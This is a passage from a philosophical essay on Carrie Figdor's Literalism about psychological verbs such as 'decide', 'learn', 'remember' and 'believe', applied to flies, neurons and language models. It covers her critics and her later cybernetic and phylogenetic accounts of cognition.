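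If we apply the Literalist's approach to the imitation fly here, this suggests that the same system may accumulate evidence in one mode and not in the other. In the reasoning mode, the models write out the tally. Still, Xue and colleagues warn that their weights describe how evidence affects answers and do not measure an internal accumulator. The main experiment also had no decision threshold, because the models had to wait for the last letter. Reasoning got somewhat shorter when the choice was easier, as the drift-diffusion model would predict, but its length depended much more on the number of letters to recount. So this is evidence that some language models can integrate evidence by writing, but only weak evidence that they decide the way people and flies do.

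### Learning

"Learn" is the easiest of the four verbs for a Literalist to extend to machines. Suri and Schultz applied the temporal difference model of reinforcement learning to neurons, and according to Smortchkova this model is Figdor's second main example in the book. It is also a machine-learning algorithm, which Gerald Tesauro used at IBM in the early 1990s to train a program that became very good at backgammon by playing against itself.

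In this model, a learner predicts how much reward will follow from its present situation and corrects the prediction when it turns out to be wrong:

error = reward + γ × next prediction − current prediction

new prediction = current prediction + α × error

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose that a dog hears a bell and then gets food worth 1, after which nothing else happens. With α at 0.5, its prediction on hearing the bell changes like this:

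| Trial | Food | Prediction at the bell | Error | New prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.44 |

The food surprises the dog less each time, and the dog is very disappointed when none comes on the fourth trial. Scientists use words such as "expectation" and "surprise" for these quantities.

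If "learn" refers to the process in the equations, Tesauro's program learns. Scientists have to find out whether the model fits dogs and neurons, but they don't have to for the program, because the equations are part of it and it stores predictions and corrects them. Wagstaff's objection fails here either way, since people learn many things without choosing to.

The "if" matters, however. Critics of the neuron studies said that the results did not require words like "expectation". García Rodríguez quotes Figdor's answer that researchers developed the model to explain phenomena "to which these concepts already applied, if for qualitative reasons". A Literalist could say that the words carry over to the program in the same way. But García Rodríguez points out that the argument then depends largely on the qualitative reasons, and a critic may doubt that they extend to a backgammon program.

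The result also covers only one kind of learning. Language models acquire most of their abilities by being trained to predict the next word in a text, which is also learning from error but needs a different model of learning. Whether they learn within a conversation is a separate question. Xue and colleagues had their models play the letter game ten times in a row without written reasoning, telling them after each game whether they had been right. The models got worse and more confident. If learning means improving with experience, they did not learn to count from the letters or the feedback.

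### Remembering

Figdor doesn't discuss machine memory in the posts, but in her last post she asks which features of a human capacity are essential to it, and that question applies well to memory. If memory only requires keeping information available for later use, computers have remembered things for decades. Ross and Favela (2019) define memory roughly this way in *A Definition of Memory for the Cognitive Sciences* so that it covers both natural and artificial systems.

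Human memory also often involves reconstructing the past rather than retrieving a record of it. After studying a list that includes "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many people later report confidently but wrongly that it included "sleep". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the way language models sometimes present plausible but false information as fact. A hard disk doesn't make such mistakes, so it is the better candidate for remembering if accuracy is essential. If reconstruction is essential, the language model is the better candidate. If remembering an event requires a sense of reliving it, there is no good evidence that either qualifies.

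Smortchkova mentions that scientists still dispute whether animals have episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. Some researchers avoid the problem by saying that scrub jays have "episodic-like memory". Figdor objects to new terms for nonhuman versions of a capacity because she thinks they help to put humans back at the top of a scale. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer suspects that she has "episodic-like memory" in mind. By the same reasoning, a Literalist shouldn't accept "memory-like" for a computer just because it is a computer. The Literalist could still conclude that a disk and a jay do different things, but would need to explain the difference and why it matters to remembering.

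### Believing

"Believe" is the hardest case because Figdor's best evidence for applying a word in a new domain is a mathematical model that fits there, and there is no agreed model of belief. Smortchkova asks how to settle a word's proper use when quantitative analogies are not available, and whether qualitative ones are then the only option. If they are, people would again be judging how much a machine resembles them, which Figdor wanted to avoid.

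Probability theory doesn't settle how to construe "belief" when the word is applied to machines. It specifies how a reasoner should revise a degree of belief when new evidence arrives, and people can check whether a system's answers follow the rule. But a spam filter can apply the same rule when it estimates how likely a message is to be junk, and the equations don't determine whether the number it stores is a belief.

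It is also unclear how much of human belief the definition should include. Grzankowski and colleagues describe two extremes. On a very detailed account, believing something includes feeling uncomfortable when evidence contradicts it, which would probably exclude machines. On a very loose account, anything that makes simple assertions or adjusts its behaviour to the context has beliefs, including a chess computer. They suggest a definition in between, on which a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and has the effects people expect of a belief. A language model with such states would have "leaner" beliefs than ours.

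A Literalist can accept this suggestion if people also have the lean kind of belief, along with emotions and self-awareness that are not essential to believing, because "believe" then refers to the same thing in both cases. If human belief is richer and machines have only a reduced version of it, the suggestion is close to the Technical view that Figdor rejects. Grzankowski and colleagues call the lean state genuinely mental, but they don't say clearly which of these they mean.

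### How AI researchers describe their systems

Figdor's argument for taking biologists' words literally starts from how they write in peer-reviewed papers. A similar argument about machines would have to start from how computer scientists write, and they increasingly describe their systems in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, examined more than 200,000 computer science abstracts from January 2023 to December 2024. The share with at least one sentence that treated a system as human-like rose from 34% to 40% overall, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on language models.

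To get these numbers, they hid the name of the system in each sentence and had a language model estimate which pronouns would fit in its place. A sentence counted as human-like if "he" or "she" was more likely than "it". Most of the abstracts came from preprints rather than peer-reviewed papers. In a separate set of more than 50,000 abstracts, mostly from conferences on language processing, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. The trend is clear, but the method measures the general tone of the writing, and a Literalist would need evidence of how often researchers write that a model decides or believes.

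Ibrahim and Cheng argue that researchers should stop relying on human comparisons by default. Calling a false statement a "hallucination" affects where people look for its cause and how they try to fix it. Talk of "deception" encourages them to look for intent, when they might learn more from the training data. Researchers also tend to assume that models should reason in words, though a model might do better working directly with its internal numerical states. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that human analogies have also led to advances, and take no position on whether language models reason or have agency.

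This is an argument about which ideas help research, so it doesn't show that the words are false or figurative. "Decide" might refer to the same thing in people and machines and still lead engineers to ask the wrong questions. But a critic could use the argument against the literal default, because if researchers use human terms partly out of habit, their usage is a weaker guide to what they mean. Some of their terms also have new technical definitions. "Attention" in a language model is a calculation of how much each part of a text influences another, and few researchers would claim that it is attention in the ordinary sense. Figdor's default allows for such exceptions, but there may be more of them in computer science than in biology.

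### Arguments that explain machine minds away

Grzankowski and colleagues say in a footnote that, to their knowledge, nobody has systematically examined what scientists mean when they attribute mental states to language models. They say they will read such statements literally unless someone offers a better interpretation, which is also Figdor's default. Neither they nor Ibrahim and Cheng mention Figdor, whose book examined the same question for living things.

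They consider two ways to explain away the apparent minds of language models. One is to show that a model's success is fragile. If it solves a problem but fails when someone changes a detail, perhaps it never had the ability. They reply that people also make odd mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer without noticing that the ark was Noah's. And language models may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks and don't see the letters. That explanation doesn't apply to the failures in *Counting on Thinking*, where the models received each letter separately. But those models did much better once they could write out their reasoning, so the failures show only that they can't count under some conditions.

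The other way is to point to a model's history or workings, such as the fact that it only predicts the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this has to be an alternative to the mental explanation, and a better one. People's behaviour can be explained in terms of neurons, yet few conclude that people have no beliefs. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is also an arithmetic problem, so a system could learn arithmetic *by* learning to predict words. "It predicts the next word" applies equally to everything a language model writes, so it does little to explain why the model solves one problem and fails another. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that the explanation works better against a model's reports of conscious experience, which it could have picked up from human writing.

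Hamlyn's remark that AI does nothing for itself and Wagstaff's point that designers make a computer's decisions are both arguments from history. For these arguments to succeed, Hamlyn would have to show that a capacity to decide can arise only through competition between organisms, and Wagstaff would have to show that a system can't decide if someone else determined how it works, but neither did so in the thread.

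Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither strategy decisively refutes the view that machines have minds, and they defend cautiously attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models. Answering these two arguments doesn't establish that the models have minds, so their view also needs positive evidence. Part of that evidence is that so many ordinary users talk to chatbots as if they had minds. Grzankowski and colleagues treat this as evidence, open to correction, about what words like "belief" mean. Figdor could not use it, because she gives scientific findings priority over everyday intuitions about who has a mind. She would need a scientific account of belief that applies to both people and machines.

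## Critics in 2020 and Figdor's later accounts of cognition and AI

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks Figdor's book helps to show why saying that a fly or a machine decides doesn't imply that it has a whole mind, feelings included. People who hesitate to use the word this way often suspect that it does. Schwitzgebel, Drayson and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh each wrote a commentary on the book for the journal *Mind & Language* in 2020, and Figdor answered all three. García Rodríguez's review led to a separate exchange in *Philosophical Psychology* the same year.

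### Minds in pieces

Schwitzgebel posted an early version of his commentary on his blog as *Against the Mind-Package View of Minds* (2019). He argues against the view that minds come as a package, so that anything with a mind has sensations and emotions, likes and dislikes, simple plans, some understanding of its surroundings, an ability to choose and a sense of where its body ends. His dog Cocoa, who prefers the bucket chair to the recliner and dislikes the cat, seems to have all of these, while a stone has none.

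He gives two reasons to doubt that the mental capacities in the package always occur together. First, a fetus becomes a child gradually and species differ by degrees, so it is hard to find a moment or an animal at which all the capacities could have appeared at once. Second, even if scientists find it useful to attribute memory or preferences to something, they may not find it useful to attribute feelings to it.

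The argument from gradual change is not conclusive, because something can come in degrees and still have a sharp beginning. In the comments, Schwitzgebel mentions John Searle's comparison with money. People can have more or less of it, but there is a sharp line between having a penny and having none. The point about usefulness is stronger, though it allows that particular mental capacities might require feelings. For example, preferring may require feelings while remembering doesn't, in which case neurons might remember things without having preferences.

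Schwitzgebel also draws a more cautious conclusion than Figdor. He writes that if her picture of the science is right, there are "pragmatic grounds" for a broad view on which many kinds of things have preferences and make decisions. This makes the broad use of the words partly a choice about which concept is useful, whereas Figdor treats it as a scientific discovery. In her reply, Figdor called the commentary mainly supportive and described its target as the Cartesian assumption that mindedness is all or nothing.

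A reader of the blog asked why only living things should count as having minds, and Schwitzgebel answered that he saw no need to limit mentality to biology. If he is right that some pieces of a mind can exist without others, a program might decide or remember without feeling anything, so evidence that it has no feelings would not show that it doesn't decide.

### Machery's older senses

Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, disagreed with Figdor about what the scientists mean. He argued that most of the uses she discusses merely extend existing senses of the words, and that these senses may be behaviourist. In everyday speech, for example, gardeners say that tomatoes like the sun, meaning that they grow well in it. If a botanist uses "prefer" in that way when writing that a root prefers damp soil, nobody has revised a concept or discovered anything about preference.

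This is close to the Technical-Behaviorist view but harder to dismiss. Figdor had challenged defenders of the Technical view to justify a new referent for nonhumans. Machery doesn't need a new referent, because the sense he has in mind is already in use. He may not need to distinguish between species either, because people can use the thinner sense about each other. "My father likes the sun" might mean only that his joints ache less in it.

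Machery's reading works less well for the fly experiments. The Oxford team tested whether a model that psychologists had built for human decisions also described flies, and it would be odd if "decision" changed its meaning halfway through that comparison. But Machery's claim is about *most* uses, so he can allow exceptions. Figdor replied that Literalism is still the best interpretation. Readers may have to choose between the two readings separately for each paper.

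Machery's reading also fits much ordinary talk about machines. Someone who complains that a phone "wants" to restart is probably just describing what it keeps doing, without any theory about its desires.

### The charge of begging the question

García Rodríguez had objected that a shared model can show which cognitive processes a fly has only if people already grant that it has some. Figdor answered in *Beyond the human standard in the cognitive domain* (2020). García Rodríguez reports in *Reply to Figdor* (2020) that Figdor gave the analogy with other human minds only a supporting role and argued mainly from scientific practice. When scientists extend a model of decision-making to flies, she argued, they assume that the flies are doing something cognitive, and they can't be faulted for not proving it, because extending a model means making that assumption.

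García Rodríguez replied that he was criticizing Figdor's argument, not the scientists. A biologist studying how a mutation affects a fly's decisions may assume that flies make decisions. In her book, however, Figdor asks whether "decide" properly applies to flies at all, and the biologist's assumption can't settle that question. He added that by "cognitive status" he had meant only having any of many particular abilities, such as making decisions or anticipating.

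This reply works against anyone who wants to prove that flies decide. But Literalism is a claim about meaning, and what speakers take for granted is good evidence of what they mean. If biologists assume that flies make decisions in the same sense as people, "decision" refers to the same thing in both cases, even if the assumption is false. Figdor still has to show that biologists assume this and not something weaker, since Machery's botanist also takes it for granted that roots prefer damp soil but may not mean "prefer" in the human sense.

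### Meaning without a core

In his review, García Rodríguez also proposed an account of psychological words that he thought Figdor had overlooked. On his No-Core view, a psychological word applies to anything that has some of the features on an open-ended list, and different things can qualify through different features. These things have nothing in common comparable to the atomic structure that all gold shares.

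García Rodríguez's list includes flexible behaviour, fitting a mathematical model, conscious feeling and having concepts. Humans have all of these, whereas neurons behave flexibly and fit a model but have no feelings, so he calls humans typical members of the category and neurons atypical ones. He thinks this explains why scientists who care about models say that neurons anticipate things, while most other people don't say this.

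Figdor replied that she is not an essentialist. In the abstract of her reply on her PhilPeople profile, she calls the No-Core proposal "one way of elaborating" Literalism. But she wondered whether "typical" was just another word for "full-blooded", which would turn the proposal back into the Technical view. García Rodríguez answered that atypical fruits are still fully fruits. Apples are typical because they are sweet and people eat them for dessert. Blackcurrants are sharp and cucumbers are not eaten for dessert, but neither is a lesser fruit. He concluded that the No-Core view is a plausible Literalist answer, so the two largely agree on this point.

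The agreement weakens Figdor's comparison with the periodic table. If no feature of cognition is essential, scientists can't settle a disputed case by looking for an essential feature, and Figdor needs another way to say how many features are enough.

García Rodríguez has a similar problem. He counts plants as cognitive partly because they behave flexibly, but the automata in his own thought experiment behave as flexibly as people, and he calls them mindless. Either the automata have some cognition, or flexible behaviour isn't enough for it. He could restrict cognition to living things, but he gives no argument for that. Without one, the No-Core view seems to imply that many machines are cognitive.

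### Human and cybernetic cognition

By 2023 Figdor had come to think that many disputes about what "really" counts as cognition are verbal, because people define it differently without noticing. In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?* (2023), she describes three conceptual schemes that scientists use, often mixed together: human, cybernetic and phylogenetic cognition.

The human scheme is the anthropocentric standard that Figdor criticised in 2018. It defines cognitive abilities by what people have or do when they think, so other creatures and machines have at most a less sophisticated "proto-" version. It also rules out machines being autonomous agents. Figdor says that Bennett and Hacker are correct from this perspective, a more favourable judgement than she gave them in 2018, but she still thinks that nobody has to adopt this perspective.

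Cybernetic cognition comes from early computing and from cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. Alan Turing, and later Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, showed how a machine could match the inputs and outputs of human mental processes. Norbert Wiener added the idea that the system processes information to achieve a goal and adjusts to its environment. In this scheme, cognition is information processing in such a feedback control system.

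In the cybernetic scheme, cognition is medium-independent, meaning that the material of the system makes no difference. Similarly, a thermostat can control the heating whether it senses the temperature with a bending metal strip or a chip. On this view, machines can have cognition as fully as people do. Figdor says that by this standard, the neurobiologist J. Z. Young was right that a computer was "just another experimental animal".

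The definitions have to be very abstract to cover so much. František Baluška and Michael Levin define memory as "experience-dependent modification of internal structure, in a stimulus-specific manner", which changes how the system responds later. By this definition, a child who has learned to avoid the neighbour's dog has memory, and so does a heating system that has learned when the house is empty.

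Figdor doesn't discuss language models in the paper. Training changes a model's internal numbers according to the text it receives, and so changes its later answers. This seems to meet Baluška and Levin's criterion. It is less clear that a language model is a feedback control system with goals, though it fits that description better when it runs as an agent that acts, checks the result and tries again.

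The cybernetic scheme also supports the kind of inference Figdor relied on in *Pieces of Mind*. She writes that, within this scheme, people can attribute an ability with equal confidence to any living or artificial system whose behaviour the same models capture. By that standard, if the real fly makes decisions, so does Wagstaff's imitation fly. Many researchers who write about cognition in plants and bacteria also use cybernetic concepts, treating survival and reproduction as the goals. Figdor describes this as "an apparently seamless conceptual takeover" of biology by an engineering perspective, and she doesn't think that perspective is the only alternative to the human standard.

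### Phylogenetic cognition

Figdor instead proposes defining cognitive abilities the way biologists define limbs and teeth. Biologists distinguish characters, which are traits defined across species, from phenotypes, which are the versions found in particular species. The forelimb is a character of the tetrapods, the group that includes amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. A bat's wing, a dolphin's flipper and a monkey's arm are different phenotypes of it. Biologists defined the forelimb by features such as its position in the body and how it develops, and ignored most of the differences in how these limbs look and work. They do not treat any one species' forelimb as the standard, so a wing does not count as an inferior arm.

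Defining abilities in this way lets researchers discover whether humans are unique. In *Individuating Cognitive Characters* (2024), Figdor gives the example of menopause, which people once thought only humans had. Biologists have since found it in killer whales and pilot whales, which was possible because the definition didn't include a human lifespan. Human reasoning is bound to be unique as a phenotype, just as human teeth are, but it takes research to find out whether other species have reasoning as a character.

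Her main cognitive example is episodic memory. At first, researchers studied it only in people, mostly by asking them what they remembered. Experiments later showed that some food-hiding birds, including scrub jays, can recall what they hid, where and when. Endel Tulving, the psychologist who defined the concept in 1972, replied in 2005 that true episodic memory also requires autonoetic consciousness, the awareness of re-experiencing one's own past, which he said only humans have.

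Researchers could drop the requirement, but Figdor thinks the concept would then be less useful, because it would no longer separate episodic memory from general knowledge. A person can know that a wedding took place without remembering being there. Nicola Clayton and James Russell kept the requirement but redefined it. They suggested that the animal must recall the event from its own position in space, which a jay might do in its own way. Figdor calls the proposal speculative, since scientists have no widely accepted test for consciousness in other species. But the new requirement has the form she wants, because it doesn't exclude birds by definition and a species could still fail to meet it.

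The cybernetic scheme can't help with this debate because it has no separate concept of episodic memory, and jays and people both have memory by Baluška and Levin's definition. The cybernetic scheme also implies that plants have cognitive abilities, while the human scheme implies that they don't. In the phylogenetic scheme the question is still open, because biologists haven't yet defined most of the characters and mapped them onto the tree of life.

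### Whether a scheme based on evolution has room for machines

Figdor thinks each of the three schemes has a legitimate claim to the word "cognition". She fits the human scheme inside the phylogenetic one, as the study of a single species' phenotypes. She leaves open how the phylogenetic scheme relates to the cybernetic one, because nobody knows which biological details matter to cognition, if any do. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that computational models of the brain leave out features of neurons that do matter. Evolved cognition might turn out to be cybernetic cognition with extra restrictions. If not, scientists might have to accept more than one kind.

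In 2018 Figdor said that the restriction of psychological words to biology was empirical and might be temporary. She doesn't return to that remark in the 2023 paper, and the phylogenetic scheme makes it harder to defend. In the 2024 article, she classes characters as "historical" kinds, so their evolutionary past is part of what makes them what they are. A robot arm may lift and grip as well as a human one, but no biologist would call it a tetrapod forelimb. If deciding is a character in this sense, a machine can't have it, no matter how it works.

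The obstacle is that machines have no evolutionary history of their own in the biological sense, not that they share no ancestor with us. A species needs such a history to have a character, but it doesn't have to inherit the character from an ancestor it shares with the other species that have it. Birds, mammals and amphibians all communicate by sound, for example, and biologists think they evolved the ability independently.

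Treating abilities as characters is also in tension with Figdor's starting point, that "decide" is like "jump" and not like "cat". It makes "decide" somewhat more like "cat", because evolutionary history then matters to both.

She could reply that scientific discoveries often narrow a concept, as they did with gold. If biologists discovered that deciding is essentially an evolved trait, the reason for limiting the concept to biology would be empirical, as she said, but the limit would not be temporary. But she presents the phylogenetic scheme as one of the legitimate ways to define abilities, so adopting it would not count as discovering such a limit.

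Figdor could instead say that machines have abilities only in the cybernetic sense. "Remember" would then refer to something more abstract in a computer than in a jay, and the Technical view would be right about machines even if Literalism were right about every living thing. She can avoid this result if evolved memory turns out to be a special case of the cybernetic kind, because jays and computers would then share the general ability. Whether her 2018 remark is defensible therefore depends largely on how the evolved and cybernetic kinds are related, which she left open in 2023.

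### Work from 2025 and 2026

Figdor has since extended the phylogenetic approach to the mind-body problem. In an online lecture for the University of Pittsburgh, *The 21st Century Mind/Body Problem* (2025), she proposed that researchers classify types of mental ability to map them onto the tree of life, and only later relate them to types of brain. Philosophers usually start instead from the human mind and ask how it relates to "the" brain.

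An article with almost the same title, *The 21st Century Mind-Body Problem*, appeared in *Philosophy of Science* on 10 August 2026. According to the abstract, the problem is becoming one of organising diverse types of minds in a hierarchy that is "non-contingently related to phylogeny", meaning that its connection with the tree of life is no accident. Figdor also discusses how this affects claims about whether artificial consciousness is possible, but gives no verdict on those claims in the abstract. A necessary connection between minds and evolution would be a problem for the view that a machine could be conscious because consciousness doesn't depend on a particular material. How serious the problem is depends on whether the connection holds for every possible mind or only for the minds of living things.

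If Schwitzgebel is right that deciding and remembering can occur separately from consciousness, even a firm conclusion about whether machines are conscious would not settle whether they decide or remember. Medium-independence bears on both questions, and Figdor has continued to work on it. The University of Iowa announced a talk by her for 23 October 2026 titled *Rethinking Medium (or Substrate) Independence in the Sciences of the Mind*.

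She also reviewed the philosopher Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, a book about how to treat humans, other animals and AI systems when it is uncertain whether they can feel. Figdor's review (2026) appeared in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* in June and opens by calling the book "a manifesto for a nonpartisan think tank". As she describes it, Birch argues from the widely accepted duty not to cause gratuitous suffering that welfare protections are needed where scientists disagree about sentience. She says he has done his best to widen the range of policies that people in power might take seriously. These remarks do not commit her to the view that any AI system is sentient.

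Literalism alone also does not determine how people should treat machines. According to García Rodríguez, Figdor argued in *Pieces of Mind* that moral status could depend on features specific to the human versions of psychological capacities, and not on what people share with bacteria. She expected Literalism to eventually weaken the habit of putting humans first, and thought this would be good. In the meantime, a Literalist could agree that a program decides and still think that switching it off does not wrong it.
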